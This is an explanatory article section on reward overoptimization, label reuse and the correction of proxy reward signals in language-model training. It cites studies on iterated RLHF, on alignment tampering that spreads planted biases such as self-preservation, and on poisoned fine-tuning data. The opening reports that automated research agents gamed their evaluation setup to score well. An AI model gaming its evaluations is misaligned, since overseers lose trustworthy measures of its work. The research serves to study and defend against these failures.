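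No practical limit on the number of submissions solved this. The agents used their submissions more carefully, and the exploits disappeared only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Other exploits bypassed the teacher. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the setup, but none of them had predicted these exploits.

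The results on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks. On code, the best method recovered less than half of the gap, which shows how much performance can drop on new data. A developer who used a trusted sample to choose among hundreds of training methods would need a second trusted sample, unused until the end, to measure how well the chosen method works.

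In a follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned automated researchers to work on ten measurable alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the automated researchers had not used, to audits of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

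## Experiments that put the correction under pressure

Training against a corrected signal changes a model's outputs, sometimes including those that people will label next, so a proxy bias measured at the start can become outdated. Developers also tend to reuse the same trusted labels many times.

### Optimizing against a reward model

Tracking what people think of a model throughout its training would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90 percent of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as optimization proceeded.

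They optimized the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The gold scores followed these curves:

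best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how strongly the curve bends downward. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. More comparisons generally gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance.

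Measuring the average bias before training would not have revealed the problem. The researchers shifted all the scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero on both scales, which made the average proxy bias on those responses zero. PPI would therefore have had nothing to subtract, yet the two scores later moved far apart.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score two points above average are then only one point above average in true quality, but average true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the labeled pairs. If longer answers were always better in those pairs, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

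DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained with DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization. Debiased DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it probably has the same risk.

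How much optimization can a given number of labels support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simple model in which the quality of each response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and contains no information about any others. The most a developer can do with it is find the best of those 2*M*. If every response is relevant to the prompt, the gain in quality is at most about

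σ√(2 × min{*K*, log 2*M*}),

where *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the label limit by only 38 percent. The formula also suggests letting *K* grow in step with log *M*. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about ten times as many candidates in best-of-*n* sampling.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log *M*), which fitted far better than *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well. Additional labels of the original kind therefore give quickly diminishing protection against overoptimization.

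### Reweighting the old labels

One possible repair is to make the old labels count differently as the model changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, train in stages. After each stage, they retrain the reward model on the original pairs, with each pair weighted by

*w* = [π(winner) × π(loser)] / [π₀(winner) × π₀(loser)].

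Here π is a response's probability under the current model, and π₀ is its probability under the model that wrote the pairs. Weighting by this density ratio should make the reward model more accurate on the current model's responses. The next stage penalizes drift from the current model instead of the original one. The method needs no new labels.

In the tests, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labeled about 278,000 pairs and also judged the results. The table shows win rates against reference responses. The first stage uses the ordinary reward model, so a two-stage run includes one round of reweighting.

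| Task and model | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate single run on summaries, the win rate rose only from 74.4 percent after four stages to 74.9 percent after five, so the benefit was leveling off.

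The weights may explain little of the improvement. In another single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6 percent and the full method reached 71.7 percent. Moving the reference point for the drift penalty while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5 percent, about two thirds of the gain. The weights were also almost equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They did not test a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, so some of the remaining gain could come from switching to a new reward model with different errors.

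The paper uses flattened weights because exact ones, like other density ratios over many steps, vary too much. Its error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the main sampling term in that bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. If the largest weight is ten times as high, it takes a hundred times as many pairs to keep that term the same size.

Language models give every possible response some probability, so the overlap condition holds in theory, but it helps little once the model writes kinds of responses that never appeared in the labeled pairs. If the model has learned to invent convincing citations and no labeled response contains an invented one, reweighting the labeled pairs cannot teach the reward model that people dislike them.

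### Collecting fresh labels

New labels on the current model's responses can reveal such a problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of labeling and training. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared new responses for 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but more slowly after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

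Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. But training it on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also prevented the collapse that too much optimization had caused in that round. Fresh labels therefore helped partly because they covered the right responses, not only because there were more of them.

Restarting each round of training from the original model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest model often failed, because a model that had already overoptimized was hard to repair even with a better reward model.

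Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from fresh labels. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances *d* add up, dividing the training into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. The formula does not cover dividing a fixed number of labels among the rounds, since β would probably get worse as each round's share shrank.

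Neither study compares reweighting with fresh labels under the same budget. Reweighting adds little training time; in one test, two rounds lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes. It seems reasonable to use it between rounds of labeling, while the model's responses still resemble the old ones.

### When the model shapes its own preference data

Collecting fresh labels relies on people being able to express what they want by comparing responses from the model in training. If the model's better responses also share an unwanted feature, people will choose that feature when they choose the better responses. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to test this in *Alignment Tampering*. On some prompts, its good answers tended to contain the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and its answers without the word tended to be worse.

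GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, only the winner contained the word, and in 0.1 percent only the loser did. Training the model on these preferences raised the share of its answers containing the word from 19 to 100 percent, both with DPO and with reinforcement learning using a reward model. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20 to 60 percent. Best-of-*n* sampling also amplified nine other planted biases, including brand promotion, sexism and self-preservation.

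More accurate labels would not have prevented this. In a survey, human raters showed nearly the same pattern as GPT-4.1, preferring the answer with the word in 36 percent of pairs and the answer without it in 1.3 percent. GPT-4.1 was not favoring the word itself, since it chose the answer without the word 79 percent of the time when two answers had similar content. The reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 77 percent of such pairs. GPT-4.1's labels correctly recorded which answer was better, but not why. An expert's labels on the original pairs would mostly have agreed with GPT-4.1's, so a trusted sample of such labels would have shown almost no proxy bias.

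Even a reward model with no preference for the word can spread it. Hahm and colleagues found the same effect in best-of-*n* sampling with four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. In one version of the model, 45.4 percent of answers contained the word on any kind of prompt. If those answers were always better, the best of *n* would contain the word unless all *n* lacked it, so the share would be

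1 − 0.546ⁿ,

or 70 percent for two answers and 91 percent for four. With a reward model trained on the tampered preferences, the measured shares were 65 and 82 percent. Selecting for quality is enough to select for whatever accompanies it.

Even with fresh labels in each round, the bias rose quickly in the second and third rounds. By the fifth, training largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly. With three reward-modeling methods designed to resist such exploitation, either the bias still spread or quality improved much less.

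A trusted sample could still help if the experts labeling it were asked a different question. They could mark the unwanted feature separately, or compare answers that differ in little else, as the researchers did to expose their reward model. Either approach requires someone to suspect the feature first. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect tampering by checking whether a model's answers fall into two distinct groups with different rewards, but the method flagged 56 percent of the prompts that should have passed.

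The researchers deliberately trained the link between quality and bias into the model, and they say it is an open question whether the link arises in ordinary training. A weaker link also raised the share, from 11 to 33 percent with best-of-16 sampling. The share did not rise when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

A developer who distrusts some training data may dilute it with clean data. This often works or at least does no harm. In earlier research, adding clean data weakened the effect of poisoned examples (ones planted to teach a model unwanted behavior), left the effect unchanged, or confined the behavior to certain prompts.

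Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found an exception in small models. They trained Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples that shared a recognizable prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, not much more than the 4.3 percent before training. When the training data also contained clean examples of similar tasks with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the shared prompt rose to 15.7 percent. A safety test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed this increase, because the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5 percent.

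They suggest that the clean examples work by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data alone, the task and the special prompt always occur together, so the model cannot learn which of them goes with the bad behavior. Clean examples of the same task lack the bad behavior, which rules out the task. Unrelated clean data had a smaller effect or none, with misalignment rates between 6.0 and 9.7 percent. The researchers also found the general pattern in an image classifier and in several experiments with harmless traits.

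This is a warning for weak-then-good training and other methods that mix trusted with untrusted data. The two kinds of data often differ in format, source or typical wording as well as in reliability, so a model could learn to behave well on material that resembles the trusted data and badly on material that resembles the untrusted data. But Clarke and colleagues studied planted examples, not the ordinary errors of an LLM judge, and mostly fine-tuned two small language models, so their results don't show that adding trusted labels is usually harmful.

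The experiments do show that checking each dataset separately is not enough, because poisoned examples that looked nearly harmless alone had a clear effect in the mixture. A developer needs to test the model trained on the final mixture, including on prompts that resemble each source of data. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as special templates, but they have not tested this.

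### Scoring repeatedly against the same labels

A trusted sample can also lose its value without any change in the model's outputs or the data. Suppose a developer tries *k* reward models that are all useless, each choosing the better of two responses half the time by luck. On *n* trusted pairs, each one's measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, which is 3.5 points for *n* = 200. The developer keeps the model with the highest score. On average that score is at most

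½ + √(log *k* / 2*n*).

The table gives the approximate average itself, assuming the models' errors are independent. The true accuracy is 50 percent in every cell.

| Trusted pairs | Best of 10 models | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55.4% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.4% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 51.6% |

A developer who tried 100 useless models on 200 pairs and kept the best would typically report an accuracy of about 59 percent. An ordinary confidence interval would extend about seven points to either side, so it would usually exclude the true accuracy of 50 percent. The interval is valid only if the model was chosen independently of the labels, but here the developer chose it because it happened to match them.

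If all the candidates are fixed in advance, the developer can allow for the number tried. The problem is worse when each score influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and random yes-or-no labels, and divided the data into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items each. They kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. Picking the single best of 10,000 useless models would have given only about 52 percent. The vote scored higher because it combined hundreds of small chance correlations with the holdout labels.

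The most reliable remedy is to use a fresh trusted sample for the final measurement. A developer with 200 labels can set 100 aside at the start and use them once, though the interval will be about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all 200.

Another remedy is to release less information, for example by telling the developer only whether each model passed. Ten checks can then produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of answers, so any fixed way of responding to the answers can lead to at most 1,024 final models. The developer can set a margin of error that covers all of them. With 200 labels and 95 percent confidence, the true accuracy could be up to 15.8 points below the measured one, compared with 8.7 points for a single model chosen in advance.

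Checks that nearly always pass reveal even less. A hundred checks with at most two failures can produce only 5,051 different sequences of results, which raises the margin to just 17 points. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose capping the number of failures. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also uses only yes-or-no answers and applies the idea to a wider class of hypotheses.

Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer sees the holdout score with random noise added, and each such case counts against a fixed budget. In the pure-noise experiment, this prevented overfitting to the holdout set, though the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points.

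That experiment had 10,000 holdout labels and used looser settings than the proof requires. With its stated constants, the theorem requires about 1.4 million labels to answer 100 questions to within ten points, with 95 percent confidence and a budget of one failure. The researchers did not intend those constants for direct use, but a few hundred labels are clearly too few for the formal guarantee.
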